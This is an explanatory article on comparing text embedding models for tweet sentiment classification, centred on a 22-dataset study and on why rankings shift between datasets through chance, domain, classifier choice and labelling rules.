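# Evaluating text embeddings on many datasets instead of one

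## Text embeddings and how they are scored

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. An embedding model converts a word, sentence or passage into a list of fixed length, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, describes each list as a point in a many-dimensional space, where the distance between two points stands in for difference in meaning. Search engines use those distances to find the passage that best answers a query, and other programs use them to group documents or spot duplicates. An embedding can also be the input to a classifier, an algorithm that predicts a label such as "positive" or "negative", which is the use examined here.

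Which texts an embedding model treats as similar depends on how it was trained. Baidya points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question near its answer, because the two may be worded very differently. So there is little reason to expect one embedding to be best at everything. Developers still tend to test new embeddings on only a handful of datasets. Barreto, Moura and colleagues (2021) criticised this habit in *Sentiment analysis in tweets*, then ran their own comparison on 22 datasets.

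### From a tweet to a label

Take the tweet "This phone is sick", written by someone who likes the phone. The first step is to split it into tokens, the units for which the model holds vectors (a vector is just a list of numbers). Many tokens are whole words, but rare words and misspellings break into pieces. BERT, a widely used language model, gets by with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook. Its vectors have 768 numbers each. Invented vectors with three numbers are enough to follow the arithmetic:

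| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| this | (0.1, 0.0, 0.2) |
| phone | (0.3, 0.6, −0.2) |
| is | (0.0, 0.2, 0.0) |
| sick | (−0.8, 0.4, 0.4) |
| average | (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1) |

The last row is the embedding of the whole tweet. A tweet of forty tokens would also end up as three numbers, which is what lets one classifier handle texts of any length. (Averaging is only one way to get a single vector out of a model.)

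Logistic regression, the simplest common classifier, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that training on labelled tweets produced the weights 4, 1 and −2 and the constant 0.1. Then z = 4(−0.1) + 1(0.3) − 2(0.1) + 0.1 = −0.2, and the probability that the tweet is positive is 0.45. Because this is below 0.5, the classifier wrongly labels the tweet "negative".

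The problem is the vector for "sick". It came from a look-up table with one row per token, so it is the same whether the text is about phones or influenza. Vectors of this kind are called static embeddings, and word2vec and GloVe are well-known examples. Static embeddings are also weak at capturing sentiment. They are trained on which words occur near which others, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so the two often have similar vectors, as Barreto and colleagues note.

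A contextual embedding avoids the look-up problem by running the whole text through a language model. BERT has twelve layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, both before and after it, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "account". To train the model, its developers selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and adjusted the model until it could predict the originals from the surrounding text. Suppose that "phone" changes the first number for "sick" from −0.8 to 0.8 and that nothing else changes. The average becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), z rises to 1.4, the probability rises to 0.80, and the label is right. In a real model, all four vectors would change, and one would retrain the classifier on them.

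### Frozen features and fine-tuning

In this example, the labelled tweets determined only three weights and a constant. The embedding model did not change, and researchers call embeddings used this way frozen features. The alternative is fine-tuning, which also uses the labelled examples to adjust the model's own parameters (about 100 million in BERT).

Fine-tuning a model usually scores higher than training a classifier on its frozen features when labels are plentiful, but the gap depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares the two methods with up to 8,192 labelled examples per dataset. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, a linear classifier on frozen features reached 87.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 94.2%. The gap was between five and just over six points on all four sentiment datasets tested, but under two points on both collections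 of news articles sorted by topic. With very few labels, the advantage can disappear. In *Signals and Queries* (2026), which used twenty labelled examples for each classifier, fine-tuning a small model did no better than logistic regression on that model's frozen features.

Frozen features suit a comparison of embeddings because everything except the vectors can stay the same, and evaluators can compute the vectors once and reuse them with every classifier. However, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research course, warns that results with frozen embeddings do not establish how a fine-tuned model would behave, and the uneven gaps above support this. An embedding that ranks first when frozen could well rank third after fine-tuning.

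A large language model can also label texts directly, without a separate classifier. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten such models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best of each kind tied overall, at 77.6 and 77.2 points. On the eight classification tasks, one of them tweet sentiment, the best embedding model scored 90.8 and the best language model 85.2. The embedding models had an advantage here, because they were paired with a classifier that used the full labelled training set, while the language models got only instructions. Some embedding models had also trained on similar data. The difference in cost was much larger. One pass over the benchmark cost $154 with the best language model and $0.11 with an embedding model that had nearly the same overall score. Embeddings are therefore the natural choice for someone who already has labels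 and needs to process millions of texts, and they are still heavily used for search and for grouping documents. According to *LLMs Meet Isolation Kernel* (2026), the best embeddings now come from large language models themselves, and a typical one with seven billion parameters produces vectors of 4,096 numbers.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. It is easy to understand, but a poor classifier can score well when most of the texts have the same label. SemEval-Fig, one of the 22 datasets in the tweet study, holds 321 tweets full of irony and metaphor, of which 47 are positive and 274 negative. The table compares a classifier that labels every tweet negative with a hypothetical one that labels tweets based on their content.

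| | Always "negative" | Imagined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tweets labelled positive | 0 | 30 |
| Positive tweets labelled negative | 47 | 17 |
| Negative tweets labelled negative | 274 | 224 |
| Negative tweets labelled positive | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| F1 for the positive class | 0 | 0.47 |
| F1 for the negative class | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The constant answer scores six points higher on accuracy, although it never finds a positive tweet. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a more extreme example in which 100 tweets in a million mention a company's pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but useless to the company.

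F1 combines precision and recall for one class at a time. Precision is the fraction of texts assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the fraction of texts belonging to the class that are assigned to it. For the positive class, the imagined classifier has a precision of 30/80, or 0.38, and a recall of 30/47, or 0.64. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is, so even perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. The constant answer has no correct positives, so its F1 for the positive class is zero by convention.

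Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so the 47 positive tweets together count as much as the 274 negative ones. This reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. The equal weighting suits someone looking for rare complaints, but someone who cares only about the total number of errors may reasonably stay with accuracy.

On SemEval-Fig, five of the fourteen static representations that Barreto and colleagues fed to a support vector machine, another common classifier, had lower accuracy than the 85.4% that the constant answer would get. Those five may still be useful, because the researchers set the classifier to give both classes equal importance. Like the imagined classifier, one set up this way will give up some accuracy to catch more of the rare class.

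Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results differ only slightly for the imagined classifier (0.67 and 0.69), but the gap can approach 0.5 when a classifier is heavily biased towards one class. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 texts right and scores 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, which is also what the tweet study did and what "macro-F1" means from here on.

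### Stratified ten-fold cross-validation

A score means little if the classifier has already trained on the texts it is tested on. Some texts can be held back for testing, but a small dataset has few to spare. Ten-fold cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by testing on every text. Researchers divide the dataset into ten parts, or folds, train a classifier on nine of them and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. The reported score is the average of the ten. "Stratified" means that every fold keeps roughly the class balance of the whole dataset; otherwise, a fold of SemEval-Fig might by chance contain hardly any positive tweets.

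Each fold of SemEval-Fig has only about 32 tweets, four or five of them positive, so a single positive tweet changes recall in that fold by 20 to 25 percentage points. The smallest dataset in the tweet study has 65 tweets, so one tweet changes accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points even over all ten folds. Differences of a point or two between embeddings on such a dataset are close to meaningless.

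### What "generalisation" can mean

Researchers may claim that an embedding "generalises" because it has a good cross-validated score. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and found no real agreement on what the word should mean or how to test for it. For decades the usual test was a random split of one dataset, in which the training and test texts differ but come from the same source. Models then began to match human scores on such splits while failing on texts from another genre or group of writers. It helps to separate three questions when comparing embeddings.

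Cross-validation estimates how well the classifier would do on new tweets collected in the same way, over the same period, and labelled under the same rules. It does not measure how well the classifier would do on next year's tweets or on tweets about another topic.

Refitted evaluation tests whether an embedding remains good when someone trains a new classifier on another dataset. The evaluator extracts the same kind of vectors from the new texts, fits new classifier weights to the new labels, and cross-validates again. The 22-dataset study is an example. A good result means that the vectors contain the information needed to do the task on many datasets, provided that each has labels.

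Cross-dataset transfer tests whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another without refitting. This is much more demanding than refitted evaluation, because the same weights must also work on the new data. In the toy example, the first number had a weight of 4, so a high value pointed to a positive tweet. Suppose that in a second dataset, full of sarcasm, a high value points to a negative tweet. Refitting would change the weight to something like −4, and the classifier might score just as well as before. The old classifier, used unchanged, would be wrong repeatedly. An embedding can therefore do very well under refitted evaluation on dozens of datasets without producing one classifier that is safe to use on a new dataset.

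*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) tested classifiers on workplace accident descriptions from sources absent from their training data. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings averaged 76.9% balanced accuracy (the mean recall across classes). That was slightly better than TF-IDF, an old method that counts words and gives less weight to those found in many documents. The embeddings did better on reports from metallurgy and from chemicals and plastics, but TF-IDF did slightly better on one company's own reports, so a test on that company alone would have favored TF-IDF.

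### Why sentiment makes a good test

Sentiment classification suits this kind of study because researchers have labelled many separate datasets for nominally the same task. The 22 datasets in the tweet study range from 65 to 12,216 tweets and from 15% to 82% positive. Their subjects include health care reform, a presidential debate, the iPhone 6, a Hobbit film and a computer game. The task is always to classify a tweet as positive or negative, so the same code and metrics apply throughout, and a change in the nominal task cannot explain a change in how the embeddings rank.

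The task varies slightly between datasets. In some, the labels describe the attitude towards a particular person, and in others they describe the tone of the whole tweet, so an angry tweet defending a politician could be positive under one rule and negative under the other. Ironic tweets raise a similar problem. This variation makes it harder to summarise the results in a single number, but it resembles what users of an embedding will face, since their own texts and labelling rules won't exactly match any published dataset.

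## What 22 tweet datasets showed that one would have hidden

The BERT paper did not test the model on tweet sentiment, and neither did the paper on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. The paper on BERTweet, a 2020 model of the same design trained only on tweets, included such a test, but on a single dataset. To fill this gap, Barreto and colleagues tested 17 representations on 22 English datasets with five classifiers, which produced 1,870 cross-validated scores. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and later in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*. Readers can look at the scores for any single dataset to see what a smaller study would have concluded.

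### The 17 representations

Fourteen of the 17 are static. Ten of these are word embeddings published between 2013 and 2018, including three versions of word2vec ("w2v" below) and two of GloVe. Several came from research on emotion. SSWE, for example, was trained on the sentiment of texts as well as their words, which helps separate the vectors for "good" and "bad". TF-IDF, the word-counting method, served as a baseline.

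The other three static representations come from BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet. Each of these models first looks up a vector for each token in a table, before any layer takes the surrounding words into account. The researchers used only these vectors, averaged over each tweet. Static RoBERTa, for instance, uses RoBERTa's token vectors in the same way as word2vec's word vectors.

For the three contextual representations, they ran each tweet through the whole model. They joined each token's outputs from the last four layers into a list of 3,072 numbers, then averaged these lists over the tokens.

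The remaining steps were the same for all 17. The researchers replaced web addresses and user names with placeholder words and lowercased the text. They then trained five classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost (which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees) and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network). They left most settings at their defaults because they wanted to compare embeddings, not find the best classifier.

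### What each dataset would have shown on its own

The paper gives the SVM's accuracy for every static representation on every dataset. Here are six of the 22:

| Dataset | Tweets | Most accurate static representation | Accuracy (%) | Static RoBERTa (%) | Static RoBERTa's place among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 65 | Emo2Vec | 78.33 | 70.48 | tied 3rd |
| Sarcasm | 71 | SSWE | 87.32 | 56.07 | 13th |
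| Hobbit | 522 | TF-IDF | 93.29 | 92.90 | 2nd |
| SemEval-2018 | 1,859 | Static RoBERTa | 86.50 | 86.50 | 1st |
| Health care reform | 1,908 | TF-IDF | 80.24 | 78.30 | 2nd |
| SemEval-2013 | 4,378 | Emo2Vec | 87.80 | 83.60 | 2nd |

Judging by the Hobbit tweets alone, a decades-old word count beats every embedding on the list. On the sarcasm tweets, the same word count comes last of the 14, with 54.64%, and SSWE looks exceptionally strong. Static RoBERTa does barely better there than the 54% that answering "negative" every time would get, but it leads by two points on SemEval-2018.

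The next table covers all 22 datasets, again using the SVM and measuring accuracy. A representation's average rank is its mean position across the datasets, where 1 is best.

| Representation | Training text | Best on | Worst on | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static RoBERTa | General English text, 161 GB | 9 | 0 | 2.6 |
| w2v-Edin | 10 million tweets | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |
| w2v-GN | Google News, 100 billion tokens | 1 | 0 | 5.3 |
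| Static BERT | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| DeepMoji | 1 billion tweets | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Emo2Vec | 1.9 million tweets | 4 | 1 | 7.0 |
| TF-IDF | None | 3 | 2 | 7.0 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, web pages and news, 16 billion tokens | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| w2v-Araque | 1.28 million tweets | 0 | 1 | 8.4 |
| SSWE | 10 million tweets | 4 | 7 | 9.1 |
| EWE | 200,000 Amazon reviews | 0 | 2 | 9.6 |
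| GloVe-TWT | Twitter, 27 billion tokens | 0 | 1 | 9.8 |
| GloVe-WP | Wikipedia and news, 6 billion tokens | 0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Static BERTweet | 850 million tweets | 0 | 7 | 11.1 |

Static RoBERTa comes first overall, but a researcher who had picked one dataset at random would have had only a 41% chance of seeing it in first place. Its strength is consistency: it is among the top five on every dataset except sarcasm. SSWE is the opposite case, with the best accuracy on four datasets and the worst on seven. A paper promoting SSWE could have reported those four datasets, all with true numbers, and left readers with a badly wrong idea of how it does elsewhere. (Static RoBERTa's first place depends on the SVM, too. Other ways of combining the results put w2v-Edin or Emo2Vec first.)

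Switching from accuracy to macro-F1 changes the leader on four of the 22 datasets. TF-IDF loses all three of its first places and falls from seventh to twelfth overall. Static RoBERTa becomes the leader on the Hobbit tweets.

### Noise and real disagreement

Some of these first places mean very little. TF-IDF's lead over static RoBERTa on the Hobbit dataset is about two tweets out of 522. On Narr, a general collection of 1,227 tweets, SSWE leads DeepMoji by 0.01 points, or less than one tweet. Emo2Vec's lead of more than seven points on the irony dataset is only about five tweets.

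The leader also changes between big datasets, by margins too wide to attribute to a few tweets, so using one big dataset would not solve the problem. SemEval-2013 and SemEval-2016 look interchangeable, since both are collections of tweets on general subjects and 73% of the tweets in each are positive. Yet Emo2Vec is first on SemEval-2013 by 4.2 points, or about 180 tweets, and eleventh of 14 on SemEval-2016, the largest dataset in the study, where it is 3.7 points behind static RoBERTa. A researcher who took either dataset as typical of general English tweets would have been misled about the other.

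### BERTweet in last place and in first

Static BERTweet did worst of the 14 static representations. It did not score highest on any dataset with any of the five classifiers. With the SVM, it got 39.29% on the irony tweets, where always answering "negative" would get 66%. These results would suggest that the model had learned almost nothing about sentiment from 850 million tweets.

The researchers compared 17 representations by ranking all 85 pairs of representation and classifier on each dataset and averaging each representation's positions. Contextual BERTweet, which uses the whole model, came first with an average position of 14.8, and static BERTweet, which uses only the model's first step, came last with 63.5. With the SVM, using the whole model raised accuracy on 21 of the 22 datasets, including from 80.61% to 95.35% on Narr. The contextual vectors are also four times as long as the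 static ones here, so some of the gain may come from the extra length rather than from context.

The exception is the Hobbit dataset. There, all three models did worse with the SVM when the researchers ran them in full:

| Model | Static (%) | Contextual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.90 | 69.15 |
| BERT | 91.75 | 83.52 |
| BERTweet | 90.03 | 83.13 |

Anyone who studied only the Hobbit tweets would have advised against contextual embeddings altogether. Changing the classifier narrows the gap between contextual and static embeddings but does not close it. The best contextual result is 87.93%, from RoBERTa with logistic regression, and the best static result is 94.82%, from static BERT with the multilayer perceptron, a difference of about 36 tweets.

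RoBERTa's accuracy depended heavily on the classifier. With the SVM, running the whole model lowered its accuracy on 12 of the 22 datasets. Contextual RoBERTa did much better with logistic regression or the multilayer perceptron, so the SVM results alone would have made it look like a poor model.

It is harder to say whether BERT or RoBERTa came second among the contextual models, because the paper contradicts itself in both the preprint and the journal version. In its dataset-by-dataset results with the SVM, BERT beats RoBERTa on 21 of 22 datasets, but its summary table and text rank RoBERTa second. A separate table of average positions for each pair of model and classifier matches the detailed results, and it reverses the summary table's order of BERT and RoBERTa for all five classifiers. Accidentally swapping the two models' rows in the summary table would produce this pattern. If that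 happened, BERT was second with the SVM and RoBERTa was second with the other four classifiers. BERTweet's first place is not affected.

### Possible explanations

Barreto and colleagues offer several explanations for these results, but they did not test any of them separately.

The researchers suggest that static BERTweet did badly because its developers trained BERTweet on at most 60 tokens at a time, while RoBERTa trained on up to 512. With less text around each token, the table may have captured less meaning. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because BERT can also take in 512 tokens and static BERT came only eleventh of 14 on average across all five classifiers. Static BERTweet also came last with four of the classifiers but ninth with the multilayer perceptron, which suggests that its table holds some useful information that the other classifiers, at their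 default settings, did not use.

The study attributes contextual BERTweet's success to its training on tweets and its vocabulary. BERTweet has 64,000 tokens, and only about a third of them are also in BERT's vocabulary. The rest include "Awww", "broo" and "hahaha", which BERT has to assemble from pieces such as "ha". The vocabulary alone cannot be enough, because static BERTweet has the same tokens and came last. Since BERTweet differs from RoBERTa in both vocabulary and training text, the study cannot separate their effects. That would require training a model on tweets with RoBERTa's vocabulary, or on RoBERTa's training text with BERTweet's vocabulary.

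A study of Portuguese tweets gives some support to the idea that the training text should match the task. Vianna, Carneiro and colleagues (2023), three of whom co-wrote the English study, compared representations on eight datasets with three classifiers. BERTimbau, a version of BERT trained on Portuguese, did best. But training on the wrong language is a much bigger mismatch than training on Wikipedia instead of Twitter, so the result is only weak evidence about slang.

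Emo2Vec and w2v-Edin did well among the static embeddings, which Barreto and colleagues credit to the use of sentiment or emotion in developing them. They add that Emo2Vec may also have gained from training on several tasks at once. But SSWE and DeepMoji were also trained on tweets and signals of sentiment, and both ranked in the middle. Comparing w2v-Edin with w2v-Araque is more informative, because both use word2vec and were trained on tweets. w2v-Edin did better, and it had about eight times as many tweets and a vocabulary more than four times as large. However, the two also differ in vector length, and w2v-Edin's developers had tuned it for detecting emotion, so the amount of data may not explain all of the difference.

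### When one dataset would have been enough

There is a good case that 22 datasets weren't needed. When each model is paired with its best classifier on each dataset, contextual BERTweet has the highest accuracy on 16 of the 22, including all 13 that have more than 1,000 tweets. Anyone who tested the 17 representations on just one of those 13 would have correctly chosen BERTweet. BERTweet's developers had reported that it beat RoBERTa on their single collection of tweets, and the larger study confirmed this.

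BERTweet also ranks first on 16 datasets when every model uses the SVM instead of its own best classifier, although they are not quite the same 16. TF-IDF beats it by 0.4 points on the health care tweets, for example, so BERTweet leads on 12 of the 13 larger datasets instead of all 13.

When each model has its best classifier, BERTweet's six losses are all on datasets of 561 tweets or fewer:

| Dataset | Tweets | Most accurate representation | Accuracy (%) |
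|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 65 | Contextual BERT | 80.48 |
| Sarcasm | 71 | SSWE | 87.50 |
| Aisopos | 278 | w2v-Edin | 95.30 |
| Sentiment140 | 359 | Contextual RoBERTa | 90.79 |
| Hobbit | 522 | Static BERT | 94.82 |
| Movie | 561 | Contextual RoBERTa | 89.47 |

Chance could easily explain some of these results. On Sentiment140, for example, BERTweet is behind by about two tweets at most. The Hobbit result is too lopsided to explain that way, which suggests that a small dataset can also be unusual in ways that matter.

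The best static representation varies across the same 13 large datasets. With the SVM, static RoBERTa leads on seven of them, and SSWE, TF-IDF and Emo2Vec lead on two each. The gaps between static representations are also smaller than the gap between them and contextual BERTweet. Across these datasets, BERTweet's median lead over the best static representation is 2.5 points, while the best static representation's median lead over the next best is 0.6 points. One large dataset can therefore reveal a big and consistent advantage, but it cannot reliably identify the best of several embeddings that perform similarly. A researcher with only one dataset does not know which of these situations they are in.

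### Newer models

BERTweet is the newest model in the study, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest. None of the recent comparisons described here repeats the experiment on the same 22 datasets, but they show similar changes in ranking among newer models.

In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Naser Moghadasi (2026) tested eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026 on two datasets of sentences from film reviews, SST-2 and MR. The models' features were frozen, and a logistic regression classifier was trained on 4,000 sentences from each dataset. Qwen3-Embedding-4B was best on SST-2, with 91.3%. Harrier-270m, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, was best on MR, with 85.9%, but only sixth on SST-2. Each winner led by only four or five sentences. The reversal between Harrier-270m and E5-large, a 2022 model, is more convincing, because E5-large won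 by 3.1 points on SST-2 and lost by 3.0 points on MR.

In the same paper, a model's rank also depended on the intended use. Naser Moghadasi also measured how well each model places sentences with the same sentiment near each other, which matters for search. On SST-2, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked first with a classifier but sixth on this measure. A classifier can learn to pick out the few directions in the vector that carry sentiment, while an ordinary similarity score combines them with all the others.

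*A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design to the tweet study. It tested frozen features from twelve recent models with four kinds of predictor on three datasets about emotion. KaLM v2, which has 12 billion parameters, was best at predicting how pleasant, intense and controlling people find some 55,000 words and phrases. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, the leaders included Gemini Embedding 001 and EmbeddingGemma, which had come sixth and eighth on the words and phrases when the predictor was a multilayer perceptron. EmbeddingGemma has only 300 million parameters. The change in order is not due to the choice of dataset alone, because rating words and phrases is a different task from labelling whole comments.

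The ranking of complete systems can also change from one dataset to another. *Comparing LLMs for Sentiment Analysis in Financial Market News* (2025) reports results on three financial datasets. On FPB, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, beat Google's Gemini by 86.2% to 80.4%. On TFN, Gemini won by 78.9% to 47.8%. On StockEmotions, a multilayer perceptron beat both. Someone who tested only on FPB would have chosen DeBERTa, which gets more than half of TFN wrong.

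Researchers still publish comparisons based on a single dataset. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (2026), for example, compares methods for classifying the sentiment of tweets using only the Sentiment140 dataset.

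## Why the ranking changes from one dataset to another

The order of two embeddings can change from one dataset to another by chance, or because the datasets test different things. Leads that arise by chance are narrow, occur mostly on small datasets, and tend to disappear when someone repeats the experiment on new texts. When the difference is real, the lead is large for the dataset's size and persists with other classifiers or on similar datasets. A published table can also mislead if its authors chose what to include after seeing the scores.

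### How far chance can move an accuracy

Suppose that a classifier would label 80% of all tweets of some kind correctly. A dataset holds only a sample of those tweets, which may happen to be easy or hard. To estimate the likely error, score each tweet 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it does not. If the probability of a 1 is p, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). Accuracy is the average of n such scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n, provided that the tweets are independent. The square root is the standard error:

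SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4/√n:

| Dataset | Tweets | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 65 | 5.0 | ±9.7 |
| Sentiment140 | 359 | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| SemEval-2016 | 12,216 | 0.4 | ±0.7 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tweets. A margin of one point takes about 6,150 tweets, and only two of the 22 tweet datasets are that large. The formula also slightly understates the margin, because tweets about the same event or by the same person are not independent.

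### Comparing two embeddings on the same texts

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be wrong. If an evaluator tested two embeddings on separate samples of 359 tweets, the variances would add, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.9 points.

Evaluators normally test both embeddings on the same tweets, which helps. A tweet full of obscure slang will probably defeat both, and this lowers both scores without changing the gap. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by ignoring every text that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Here are invented results for 359 tweets:

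| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 270 | 24 |
| A wrong | 10 | 55 |

Embedding A gets 81.9% right and B gets 78.0%. The 3.9-point gap is well inside the 5.9-point margin for separate samples, but A and B were tested on the same tweets. On 325 of them, both are right or both are wrong, so only the other 34 help show which is better. A alone is right on 24 of those. If A and B were equally good, each of the 34 would be like a coin toss, and 34 tosses split 24–10 or more unevenly only 2.4% of the time, so A's lead is probably real. The usual shortcut, (24 − 10)²/(24 + 10) = 5.8, supports the same conclusion because 5.8 is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level.

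Now suppose A alone is right on 64 tweets and B alone on 50. The accuracies could be the same as before, but the shortcut gives 1.7, which is far from significant. A table of accuracies does not include these counts, so readers cannot run the test unless the researchers also publish the prediction for each text. Readers can still use the margin for separate samples as a rough check. Emo2Vec's lead of seven points on the irony tweets is well below that margin, while its lead of 4.2 points on SemEval-2013 is almost three times the margin.

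Current models often score too closely to separate, even on many datasets. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 22 main tasks, ranked 93 models and found no statistically significant difference between any two of the top six.

### Random seeds and training samples

McNemar's test compares two classifiers that are already trained, so it doesn't account for how their scores might change if they were trained again. Random forests and neural networks use random numbers during training, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Logistic regression and support vector machines end up with essentially the same weights whatever the seed.

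In *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2017) trained several neural networks five times each on six sentiment datasets. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.3 to 3.1 points. On YouTube comments about tablets, one small LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) averaged 63.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A version that reads in both directions averaged 65.6%. Training each network only once could easily have produced the opposite order. A simple classifier on frozen features probably varies less, because it has far fewer parameters to train.

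The choice of training examples can also affect the ranking. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, drew 50 random training sets of each size and tested every resulting model on the same held-out data. The models predicted numbers, such as the strength of concrete, so the effect sizes do not carry over to tweets. With 50 training examples from an artificial dataset, the two best methods had average errors of 0.192 and 0.206, with standard deviations between draws of 0.015 and 0.017. The typical effect of drawing a different training set was therefore as large as the gap between the methods.

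Some of the reversals in that study were not due to chance. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, one method was almost certainly better than the other with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. Averaging over draws does not remove this kind of reversal, because some methods gain more from extra data than others. The ranking of embeddings could change for the same reason between a dataset of 65 tweets and one of 12,216.

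### Vocabulary and domain

The study by Barnes and colleagues includes a clear case of an embedding that suits some datasets and not others. They tested the method behind SSWE, which learns word vectors from tweets and uses emoticons or hashtags as a rough guide to sentiment. The table gives its accuracy at its best vector length, next to that of a simple word count:

| Dataset | Sentiment-trained embeddings (%) | Word count (%) |
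|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments on cars | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| YouTube comments on tablets | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| Tweets (SemEval-2013, three labels) | 66.8 | 65.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Film reviews, two labels | 74.0 | 80.7 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 36.9 | 40.3 |

The embeddings beat all the other methods on both sets of YouTube comments, but lost to the word count on every set of reviews. The researchers had expected good results on tweets but not on YouTube, and suggested that the comments resemble tweets in their informal style. To check, they counted six emoticons in each dataset. The counts for film and hotel reviews differed significantly from those for tweets, but the counts for YouTube comments did not.

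This explanation is plausible, but six emoticons are a weak measure of style, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that two datasets are alike. Similarity to Twitter cannot be enough for SSWE to do well, because it came last on seven of the 22 tweet datasets with a support vector machine. "Tweets" may be too broad a category, since vectors learned from cheerful chat about daily life may help little with arguments over health care reform.

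Rankings can also change when a dataset's wording changes but its task stays the same. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests this by rephrasing, translating, lengthening or shortening the texts. On English data, the rankings before and after had an average Kendall's tau of 0.555, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict. About 22% of the pairs of models changed order. Three runs of the same kind of rewriting produced rankings closer to one another than to the original, so randomness in the rewriting was not the main cause of the changes.

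Some models have an advantage on some datasets because they were trained on closely related data. *MTEB-BR* includes a Portuguese translation of MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Models trained on either version ranked higher on the translation than on search tasks originally written in Portuguese, but a model whose developers had left MS MARCO out of its training did not.

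### Labelling rules and annotator disagreement

Models can rank differently on two datasets with the same texts if the labels differ. The film reviews in the table above come in a version with five labels, from "strong negative" to "strong positive", and a version with two, which drops the neutral sentences. With two labels, the best result for a convolutional network, which detects short telling phrases, was within half a point of the best LSTM, but with five labels it was five points behind.

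People also apply the same labels differently. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that 83 native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets went through labelling twice, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used the same measure to compare a classifier's answers with the human labels:

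| Language | Agreement between annotators | Classifier's best agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators sets an approximate upper limit on a classifier's performance. The Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, just below that limit, while the English one was still improving at 90,000. The Bulgarian result shows that the limit is not exact, and the researchers consider it unreliable when agreement is below 0.4.

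Labelling errors shrink the measured differences between embeddings. If 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), because it matches a wrong label only when it makes a mistake. True accuracies of 90% and 85% become 82% and 78%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, so chance can reverse it more easily. This may partly explain why Mozetič and colleagues found no significant difference between most of their six classifiers, although five of the six were variants of the support vector machine and might have scored alike anyway.

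A dataset's apparent difficulty can depend on who labelled it, because disagreement isn't always random. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets, and one was much more consistent than the other when labelling the same tweet twice (an alpha of 0.760 against 0.590). The classifier stopped improving after training on 30,000 of the less consistent annotator's tweets, but was still improving when it had used all of the more consistent annotator's.

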